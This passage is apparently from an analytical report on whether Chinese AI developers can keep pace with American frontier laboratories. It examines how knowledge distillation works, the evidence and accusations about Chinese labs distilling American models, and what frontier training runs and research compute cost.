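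The evidence counts against the exclusion claim if it means that followers stay behind a given level for years. The longest lag in Epoch AI's comparisons is 14 months, and most estimates for 2026 fall between two and ten months. But we can measure a full lag only after followers reach the level. In July, Kimi K3 still scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, and it could not achieve code execution in Chrome. Exclusion may last longer for the hardest tasks than the averages suggest.

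These lags also describe followers who can still draw on the leaders' work, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if American companies slowed down, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. Part of what Chinese models can do comes from China's own computing power, researchers and data. The rest comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in research. If the American part is large, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag mostly measures how quickly Moonshot can copy, and Moonshot's models might improve much more slowly without new American models to learn from.

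## What distillation transfers and what it depends on

Distillation is the best documented and most disputed form of help that Chinese developers may get from American laboratories. American security agencies call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, while Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models, thinks it matters less with each generation. Both sides agree that it happens but disagree about how much one model can learn from another.

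### From probabilities to text

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), in which they trained a small "student" network to match all the probabilities of a large "teacher". A network computes a raw score zᵢ for each option i and converts the scores into probabilities:

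pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it during training makes the unlikely options count for more. Suppose that for one image of a handwritten 2, the teacher puts 98% on 2, 1.5% on 3 and 0.5% on 7. At T = 2 those become 84%, 10% and 6%, so the student also learns that this 2 looks a bit like a 3, which it couldn't learn from an ordinary label that gives only the right answer.

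On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, the large network made 67 mistakes, and a smaller one trained in the usual way made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74. In another run, Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected one parameter that made it answer "3" too rarely, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the large network gave to 3 on images of other digits.

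Companies that sell access to a model through an API don't provide the information this method needs, as Lambert explained in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Most people now use "distillation" to mean a simpler method, in which a developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the answers, and trains its own model to predict them token by token.

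The two methods are mathematically close. If p is the teacher's probabilities and q is the student's, Hinton's student (at T = 1) minimises −Σ p(i) log q(i), summed over every option i. A student that learns from text minimises −log q(i) for the one token i that the teacher wrote. Since the teacher writes token i with probability p(i), the average over many answers comes to the same sum. The text therefore provides a noisy version of the same training signal, and a developer can make up for the noise by collecting more text.

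So ordinary paid access is enough for distillation, and the answers a company sells can also be used as training data. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, but these contract terms don't make the answers less useful for training.

Working with text even has an advantage, because the developer can discard the wrong answers and train only on the teacher's best outputs. Student models sometimes outperform their teachers this way. Lambert thinks careful distillation from the larger Claude Opus helps explain why Claude Sonnet was for a time Anthropic's best model.

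### What the students learned

The first attempts to copy ChatGPT were disappointing. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters found the resulting models competitive with ChatGPT, but tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving showed that they had closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on kinds of questions that were heavily covered in the training data. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style without its accuracy. Training on more of ChatGPT's output barely improved them, while starting from a larger base model helped.

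DeepSeek had much more success in January 2025. It used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, and trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on them. The table below gives the percentage scores that Epoch AI collected. AIME is a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, MATH is a broader set of competition problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token (R1 has 671 billion in total).

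| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smaller the student, the lower its score, but the drop was very uneven. The smallest student had 86% of R1's score on MATH and only 36% of its score on AIME. On GPQA it got 33.8%, where guessing among the four options would get 25%. It seems that a small model can hold the method for solving familiar kinds of problem but not the scientific knowledge. (The two smallest students also had a head start in mathematics, because DeepSeek began with versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already specialised in it.)

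Several things had changed since 2023. DeepSeek used about 27 times as much text as the Berkeley researchers. R1's answers included its reasoning, so a student model could learn how to reach an answer as well as what one looks like. The Qwen models were also far stronger before distillation than the Berkeley researchers' base models, which fits the Berkeley finding that the base model matters most.

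DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead of R1's answers. That model scored 47.0% on AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled one, so distillation worked much better for a model of that size. But R1 itself had learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's researchers expected that going beyond the current limits might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

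Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how much compute distillation saves by working out how much more pretraining an ordinary model would need to match the distilled Qwen models. The saving was several-fold on GPQA but several orders of magnitude on MATH. He found such a big difference suspicious and looked for cases where distillation had preserved a broad range of abilities.

Olmo 3, a fully open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth as many training tokens. Distillation was only part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving in tokens. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than their teachers, yet voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tests that need a lot of knowledge, as R1's smaller students did.

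Savings in tokens and savings in parameters are different, and neither converts easily into a saving in compute. Ho's guess that distillation gives a several-fold saving, but not a tenfold one, is a reasonable reading of the little evidence available.

### What a teacher can't supply

Reinforcement learning has to use the student model's own attempts, because it works by making the model more likely to repeat the steps it took that led to a reward. According to Interconnects, generating these attempts takes most of the computing in reinforcement learning, and a developer can't use a stronger model's attempts instead.

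Distillation is mostly used in the earlier stages of training. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, describes it as most useful when a model enters a field where it is weak. A developer might collect problems in advanced physics, have a frontier model solve them, and train the new model on the solutions. This gives the model a starting point for a long process of data filtering and reinforcement learning. Because laboratories now put much more of their effort into that later process, Lambert thinks distillation contributes a smaller share of final performance than it used to.

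The strongest model often isn't the best teacher, either. Lambert and Brand describe how builders of open training data have tried replacing an old teacher, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, with much better models without producing better students, and nobody knows why. Lambert wasn't even sure that full access to Claude's reasoning would make an Olmo model smarter.

The technology analyst Ben Thompson has argued that reinforcement learning makes distillation more important, because a strong model can grade a weaker one's attempts. Lambert replied that a big training run involves perhaps 20 to 40 million attempts, so using a top model as the grader would be "insanely expensive". That may exaggerate the cost. If each attempt were 25,000 tokens long and the grader cost $10 per million tokens, reading 30 million attempts would cost $7.5 million. Long agent tasks would cost several times more, but a company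 training frontier models could still afford them. Speed is a better objection, because a training run goes much faster with a small grader on the developer's own machines. Lambert also doubts that a stronger grader would give better results.

Lambert and Brand also point out that if copied answers were enough, everyone could catch up with Kimi K3 by training on its output. Thinking Machines, an American company, has done something like this with an earlier model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It pretrained its open model Inkling independently, then began fine-tuning it on text from K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Lambert called Inkling's scores "decent but not frontier". This is only one case, but it fits his view that distillation gives a developer a start and leaves most of the work to do.

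### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of training on Claude's output in breach of its terms. The table shows the counts from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The last column assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, as Lambert did for Moonshot and MiniMax.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main skills targeted | Estimated tokens |
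|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | 1.5–4 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, vision | 34–85 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | 130–325 billion |

Lambert thought DeepSeek's share of the Claude data was too small to noticeably affect its next model, but that the other two companies had enough to matter. All of Olmo 3's worked examples for fine-tuning totaled 20 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have had more than ten times that from Claude alone. But Interconnects treats quantity as a crude measure, because researchers have often seen training on a teacher model's answers make the student model worse.

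One detail in Anthropic's account counts against Lambert's doubts about strong teachers. Anthropic released a new model while it was monitoring MiniMax's traffic, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of that traffic to the new model. MiniMax evidently thought the newest teacher was worth using. It may have been wrong, but it was paying for the answers and could see how they affected its own models.

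Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies using distillation to extract American models' capabilities. Analysts can also look for evidence that doesn't depend on the accusers by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. The results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's output to training on Gemini's. Ho wasn't sure how much weight to give this, and had also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have learned from DeepSeek's.

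In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went much further, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of copying American models on an industrial scale. They describe distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the sophistication of the copying and its scale, which they put at billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. But we can't tell from the scale of the copying how good the companies' models would have been without it.

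Some of the agencies' details are also hard to believe. They list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek updated both models after their first release, but it can't have copied GPT-5 by mid-2025.

The agencies also report that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thought Fable 5 had probably come out too late to have any effect. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about five weeks after Fable 5's release, which left plenty of time to collect answers but little to train on them. Fable 5 could therefore have affected at most the last stages of training.

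Anthropic has since tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, nearly seven times its February figure, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning.

### Who gains from each account

The Chinese embassy in Washington called White House accusations of intellectual property theft "pure slander", Lawfare reported. In talks with American officials in Chengdu in July, Chinese regulators instead defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft but promised nothing specific, according to a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

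An American official told Reuters that Washington considered industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three were anonymous, and none offered a measurement.

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long argued for export controls on chips. Rapid Chinese progress looks like evidence that the controls don't work, unless the progress comes from copying Claude, as Anthropic says much of it does. The security agencies' account supports their government's policy. The Chinese account protects Chinese companies from penalties and credits their engineers. Lambert builds open models, has trained them on other models' output, and wants distillation to stay legal. But his argument rests on how training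 works, which other researchers can check, unlike Anthropic's traffic logs.

Anthropic and Lambert also disagree about chips. Anthropic argues that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so export controls limit copying too. Lambert sees copying as a way around a chip shortage, because a developer that buys answers is in effect using the seller's hardware. A former Alibaba engineer similarly told Reuters that distilling helps a Chinese team because it can pay for the answer to a hard question once and then reuse it. Bought answers can replace the chips that would have generated training data, but not the chips needed for pretraining or reinforcement learning. Export controls would therefore still hurt a company that distils, though less than one that doesn't.

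### What should happen if the leaders restrict access

Some people think distillation destroys exclusivity, because a laboratory can't sell a capability without also selling the means to copy it. Others think it shows that followers depend on having a leader to copy. Both can be true while the leaders sell their best models to almost anyone, so a better test is whether followers fall further behind when the leaders stop selling them.

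The lag formula used earlier gives a rough prediction of how much distillation shortens a follower's lag. Suppose distillation multiplies the follower's effective resources by d, and everyone's effective resources grow g-fold a year. Losing distillation then adds ln d / ln g years to the lag. At g = 24, that is 2.6 months for a twofold benefit, 4.1 months for a threefold one and 6.1 months for a fivefold one. If Ho's "several-fold" means threefold, Moonshot's four-month lag in August would have been about eight months without distillation.

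In that model the lag grows once and then stays at its new level, because the follower's own research continues as before. If followers instead got nearly all their new capabilities from the leaders, they would almost stop improving, and the lag would grow by nearly a month every month. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned of a similar danger in 2024, after building a training set of 10,750 examples from about 5,000 answers by OpenAI's o1. They wrote that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

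Most forecasts are less severe. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that frontier models' output is an efficient way to start a new model on reasoning, but doesn't think losing it would massively hamper Chinese laboratories. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most, since companies like ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. By contrast, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that Chinese developers are losing tactics they have long relied on, as American companies and the US government clamp down together.

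The test has partly begun. OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to distil, and one person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date and released the smaller GLM-5.4 instead. A source partly blamed the safeguards for the delay, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Restrictions seem to cause delays, but the evidence is a few anonymous accounts of missed schedules, and nobody has yet measured a longer lag.

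Moonshot responded by distilling models from Google and Meta. *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, from The Information, describes many Chinese developers also switching to Gemini. If Lambert is right that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, they may lose little by switching. They can also distill open models. The American agencies list gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had already made free to download, among the models that Moonshot distilled.

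This makes distillation hard for any one laboratory to stop. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI blocked every attempt to copy their models, followers could still learn from any other model of similar strength. The few-projects picture's exclusion claim therefore depends on all the leading developers restricting access together. They might manage that because there are so few of them, but each has a commercial reason to keep selling access.

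Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in November is some evidence against severe dependence, since Moonshot released it well after Anthropic began strengthening its defences. But Moonshot may have collected much of its data before the restrictions tightened, and K3.1 Pro was an update to an existing model. Kimi K4 and GLM-5.5 will be better tests.

Even those results will be hard to interpret. Since 19 November, American rules have required data centres abroad to get a licence before they provide Chinese AI companies with more than a set amount of computing from advanced American chips. Moonshot, which trains its models on computing rented overseas, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. That would push Kimi K4 to around mid-2027. A longer lag next year could therefore come from losing access to chips, to teacher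 models or to both. Zhipu should suffer less from the new rule because, as Constantin notes, it has partly opened its own data centre with Chinese chips. If it still fell as far behind as Moonshot, that would suggest distillation had mattered a good deal.

Lawfare and Lambert both expect chip restrictions to achieve more than attempts to block distillation. A laboratory could protect its best model from distillation completely by keeping it off the market, but Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will stop selling API access soon.

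## What a frontier model costs, and what a frontier laboratory costs

A developer that can't copy the leaders has to pay for its own research, so the number of possible competitors depends on what that research costs. People often say that training costs have risen into the billions, but whether they are right depends on which of three costs they mean. The smallest is the cost of the final training run. Research compute adds experiments, generating training data, and training models that are never released. Total compute also includes serving customers.

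OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to final training runs for released models, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The phrase "the cost of training" could refer to either figure.

### The forecast of billion-dollar runs

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, June 2024) estimated the cost of the final training run for 45 models, each among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. Each estimate included electricity and a share of the hardware's cost, based on how much of the hardware's useful life the run took up. By this method, the cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0 to 3.1). If the trend continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only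 the best-funded organisations could afford.

"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" also estimates training costs from the price of renting the same chips in the cloud. These estimates are about twice as high as those based on owning the chips, but they grow at a similar rate, 2.6-fold a year. For four models, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, the paper also includes the cost of experiments and staff. Hardware made up 47–67% of the total, staff 29–49% and energy only 2–6%.

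The forecast was about the largest runs. To conclude from it that only a few organisations can build the best models, we have to assume, as was natural in 2024, that the best models come from the largest runs.

### Under 10^26 operations

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 don't fit it, because they took less than 10^26 FLOP to train and some of them advanced the frontier. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on X that this figure covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining. Kaplan also said that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

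Anthropic had a reason to publish this, because several American laws apply only to models above 10^26 FLOP and the company has been asking for a lower threshold. But it knows how much compute it used, which outsiders were guessing at.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who has published many estimates of training compute, pointed this out in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. He thinks the models below the line probably include Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8. Mythos and Fable, the largest Claude models, could have used more, and so probably could Opus 5.5. His own earlier guess for the Opus 4 models had been 3 × 10^26 operations, which he has now cut, so he is one of the outsiders whose estimates were too high. (His old figure also assumed a less precise number format that chips process faster, so the two counts aren't quite comparable.)

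The caveat matters because Fable 5.2 is the best released model. If the Fable models took several times 10^26 FLOP to train, reaching the top of the public frontier still takes a bigger training run, though smaller runs get close.

### The price of one run

Denain and Wu convert operations into dollars like this:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves, and at 40% utilisation an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours, and costs $140 million to $210 million at $2 to $3 per chip-hour. A cluster of 25,000 H100s would finish it in just under four months.

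The table applies the same prices to other models, using estimates of training compute from Epoch AI where Epoch has published them. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and the last two rows are Nesov's guesses.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Price of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 4.0 × 10^24 | 2.8 million | $6–8 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 4.0 million | $8–12 million |
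| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 15 million | $29–44 million |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 46 million | $92–138 million |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 69 million | $140–210 million |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 347 million | $0.7–1.0 billion |
| Claude Fable 5, if Nesov is right | 3.0 × 10^26 | 208 million | $420–630 million |
| Anthropic's next large model, if Nesov is right | 1.5 × 10^27 | 1.04 billion | $2.1–3.1 billion |

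These are prices on one kind of chip at recent rental rates, so they don't show what each developer paid. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on older, less efficient hardware, for example, and Altman said in 2023 that it had cost more than $100 million.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. Denain and Wu use 15–35% for pretraining because they were pricing runs on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. With those values and their rental prices of $1.50 to $3, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million. Reinforcement learning is even less efficient, since the model spends much of its time generating attempts one token at a time. If half of the operations went on reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and the rest on pretraining at 40%, the cost would rise to between $350 million and $530 million.

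Even the highest of these figures is well below a billion dollars. A fair comparison with the 2024 forecast would use an even lower figure, because Cottier and colleagues based their forecast on the cost of owning the chips, which is about half the cost of renting them.

Cottier and colleagues' forecast may still come true for the largest runs, but developers haven't needed a run that large to reach the frontier. Grok 4's run nearly met the forecast in July 2025, at least at rental prices, but OpenAI took the lead a month later with a run about an eighth of the size. Anthropic has postponed its next large pretraining run to January 2027, and if Nesov's guess is right, that run would cost more than a billion dollars by either method.

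### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Open models have been much cheaper to train. Around the end of 2025, strong ones such as Zhipu's GLM-4.7, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2 took between 4 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP takes about 3.5 million chip-hours and costs $7 million to $10 million. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is bigger and probably cost a good deal more.

The best-known price in AI, DeepSeek's $5.6 million for training V3, belongs to this group. In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated this by multiplying about 2.79 million H800-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Those hours amount to roughly two months on a cluster of 2,000 chips. The cost agrees well with the calculation above, and there is no good reason to think DeepSeek made it up.

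But the $5.6 million covered only the final run. DeepSeek said in the same report that the figure excluded its earlier research and its experiments on model design, algorithms and data. The figure also left out salaries. A company that wanted to repeat the work would need a cluster for much longer than two months, because it would first have to find out what to train.

We can guess DeepSeek's total spending on research compute from two other Chinese laboratories, MiniMax and Zhipu, which spent 12–23% of their research compute on final runs. If DeepSeek's share was similar, it spent between $25 million and $46 million on research compute for every $5.6 million of final runs. That is still cheap by American standards, but it is four to eight times the $5.6 million reported in headlines.

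### What laboratories spend on research

MiniMax and Zhipu had to disclose their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu took the research compute figures from those disclosures and estimated the cost of each company's final training runs from the models it released. They matched each period's spending to models released one quarter later, since developers pay for a model before they release it.

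| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share on final runs | Final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The shares are rough. About 40% of the estimate for MiniMax's final runs comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without it, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Zhipu's figure includes only computing it bought from other companies, not research on its own machines, so its true share may be lower. The shares also measure dollars rather than operations. Chips sit idle more often during research, when jobs fail or wait for each other, so final runs make up a larger share of operations than of spending.

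Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a higher share on final training than OpenAI does, because a company that learns from the leaders can skip many experiments. MiniMax fits that expectation if we count Hailuo, but Zhipu doesn't. With only three companies and such wide margins of error, we can't tell from the data how much research a follower avoids. But the data show that even companies well behind the frontier spend several times as much on research as on final training.

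Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on "training" and $2.7 billion on serving customers in 2025, according to figures that The Information reported near the end of that year. Epoch AI relied on these figures and takes "training" to mean all research compute. On that reading, research took about 60% of Anthropic's computing budget. The share was about 79% at MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025 and about 95% at Zhipu in the first half.

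The followers' higher shares mostly mean that they had few customers. Although Anthropic's research budget was far larger, its research compute cost about 90 cents for every dollar of revenue, compared with $2.70 for MiniMax and nearly $7 for Zhipu.

These figures come from projections and second-hand reports, but better ones should follow. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) lists the allocation of computing among three measures that the company thinks the public should see. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check the numbers.

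### Total computing

Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is close to $40 billion a year at that rate. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

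At $10 billion a quarter, Anthropic spends about $109 million a day on computing. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million to $210 million, which is less than two days of that spending. Anthropic was using about 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and if it could have put them all on one run, it would have finished 10^26 FLOP in under two and a half days.

Much of that computing serves customers, though. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that these chip counts include both research and inference (running the finished model), and inference has probably taken a growing share as Anthropic's revenue has grown. Research would have cost $6 billion in the third quarter if it still took 60% of the budget, or $3 billion if its share had fallen by half. Even $3 billion would pay for at least 14 runs of 10^26 FLOP every three months, and Anthropic releases far fewer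 large models than that.

Research compute passed a billion dollars a year at OpenAI by 2024 and at Anthropic by 2025. Total spending on compute is now in the tens of billions. The final training run for a leading model has mostly cost hundreds of millions or less.

### Why experiments cost more than the final run

A laboratory may train its final model only once, but it has to test many ideas to decide what that model should be. In an invented example, a laboratory tests 400 ideas at a hundredth of the scale of its final run, then retests the best 20 at a tenth. It then trains two full-size models and releases the better one. The small tests cost as much as four final runs, the medium ones as much as two, and the rejected model as much as one. The released model accounts for one-eighth of the total, or 12.5%, which is similar to Zhipu's share.

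The laboratory can't save much by keeping all its tests small. Methods that become more valuable with scale can even make small runs worse, as Davidson notes, so a developer that tested one only in a small run would reject it. A method that works in a small test may also fail in a run that costs $200 million.

Developers also keep improving a model after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), so most of the improvement must have come from later training. Anthropic now runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises on. Building, testing and repairing each one takes computing power, even if it is never used to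 train a released model.

Kaplan can therefore think that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research, and still consider computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in its account of the post, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reconciles these views on the grounds that laboratories still need enormous amounts of computing for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, even if no single run is very large.

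### How much computing past innovations needed

If experiments are the main expense, the next question is whether they have to be. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, he went to the paper that introduced it, added up the operations in all the experiments it reported, and recorded the speed of the hardware.

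The innovations took little compute to develop. Half of the 36 would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, or on a machine with eight H100s. Nine, seven of them from universities, needed almost no operations. Most of these nine were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which researchers could check without training a whole model.

At the rental prices used above, the experiments in the original Transformer paper would cost less than $100 today. Those for multi-head latent attention, DeepSeek's method for saving memory, would cost $220,000 to $330,000. The most expensive innovation on the list, a way of training models to predict several tokens at once, would cost $530,000 to $800,000. Adding up Barnett's figures for all 36 gives about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or $2 million to $3 million. That is less than DeepSeek's bill for the final run of V3. (Real experiments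 use chips less efficiently, so the true price would be several times higher.)

This is strong evidence that a small group can have an important idea. Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone would probably not slow the discovery of new algorithms much, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough hardware.

Barnett's study is weaker evidence that a small group can do what OpenAI or Anthropic does. He counted only experiments that made it into the published paper, leaving out failures, early exploration and most of the later work that checked whether an idea still held up at larger scale. That later work can cost far more than the original paper. The Transformer shows why it matters, because its advantage grew with the size of the model. The list also omits secret methods from closed laboratories and anything from the later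 stages of training, where developers now put much of their effort.

On the other hand, researchers with less computing power would probably have wasted less of it. Barnett says his figures aren't the minimum these innovations required, since people design experiments that use less computing power when they have to.

Some innovations need a large machine but not many operations. One method for splitting a model across chips took a negligible number of operations but ran on hardware about as fast as 480 H100s. A newcomer could rent such a cluster for a few days if the owner would agree to so short a rental.

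The compute used to develop each innovation has also grown, by 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4) when innovations that needed almost no operations are excluded. The speed of the hardware used rose 2.1-fold a year. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so experiments have become more expensive as well as larger. If these trends hold until 2028, a typical innovation will need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s. That would cost roughly $2 million at today's prices, which a well-funded start-up or a large university could still afford.

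OpenAI spent $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than final runs, far more than the $3 million for 36 successful ideas. Some of the difference must be waste. The rest paid for failures, data, unreleased models and the search for a combination of methods that works at full scale.

### What it costs to stay in front

If the entry-cost claim is about the price of one training run, it now looks wrong for most leading models. Hundreds of companies and governments could raise $200 million. If one of them had the complete recipe for a Claude model from 2026, the data, and a team able to use them, it could probably afford to train a copy.

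No one gives a developer the recipe for a frontier model, and the recipe goes out of date. Between March 2023 and June 2026, 18 models held the record on Epoch AI's index, about one every two months. A developer that set every record with a new run of 10^26 FLOP would spend about $0.8–1.2 billion a year on final runs. If those runs made up 9.6% of its research compute, as at OpenAI, all of its research compute would cost $8–12 billion a year. This estimate is crude, because many of the 18 models were improved versions of earlier ones and didn't need a new run from scratch, but it suggests why a laboratory can need billions of dollars even if each model costs millions.

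A simple model shows what happens to a rival with less. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work, and compute is useful only if researchers have experiments worth running, so a shortage of either limits what the other can achieve. With equal labour and a tenth of the leader's research compute, a rival would progress at about 35% of the leader's speed. To keep up, it would need about 6.6 times the leader's labour. These figures depend on assumed exponents, but labour and compute would still limit each other if the exponents were somewhat different.

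The formula describes a developer that has to discover everything for itself, which followers don't have to do. MiniMax and Zhipu each had between a fortieth and a twentieth of OpenAI's research budget, though the figures cover slightly different periods, and they fell behind by months rather than decades. In 2025, a respectable follower needed roughly $150 million to $250 million a year in research compute, while OpenAI and Anthropic each needed $4 billion or more.

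A challenger might not have to spend as much as the leaders do. OpenAI and Anthropic buy as much computing as they can partly because they can get the money. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from a case study of Anthropic that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. A company in that position has little reason to find out how cheaply it could do the same research. However, Meta and xAI have both spent at this level without leading, which suggests that spending this much may not be enough to lead.

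A challenger would also have to commit money years ahead. Anthropic's computing commitments could reach $750 billion, against revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Parekh (2026), writing in *AI* about the company's draft prospectus. The commitments include $111 billion for Google Cloud, $110 billion for Amazon's cloud and more than $160 billion for Broadcom chips. Up to $150 billion of the total was still under negotiation. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a rival building its own data centre would need about $38 billion up front for each gigawatt of capacity.

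The entry-cost claim therefore survives only as a claim about staying in front, which requires a developer to find its own new methods every few months and so takes a research budget that few can match. The evidence for this is good but indirect. Nobody with a small research budget has yet taken the lead, but the leaders' spending shows only that their budgets have been enough. A small laboratory could still get ahead for a while if it made a discovery and kept it secret. The innovations on Barnett's list show that such a discovery needn't cost much, but all of them are public, so the large laboratories could use them too.

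## Unreleased models and AI-assisted research

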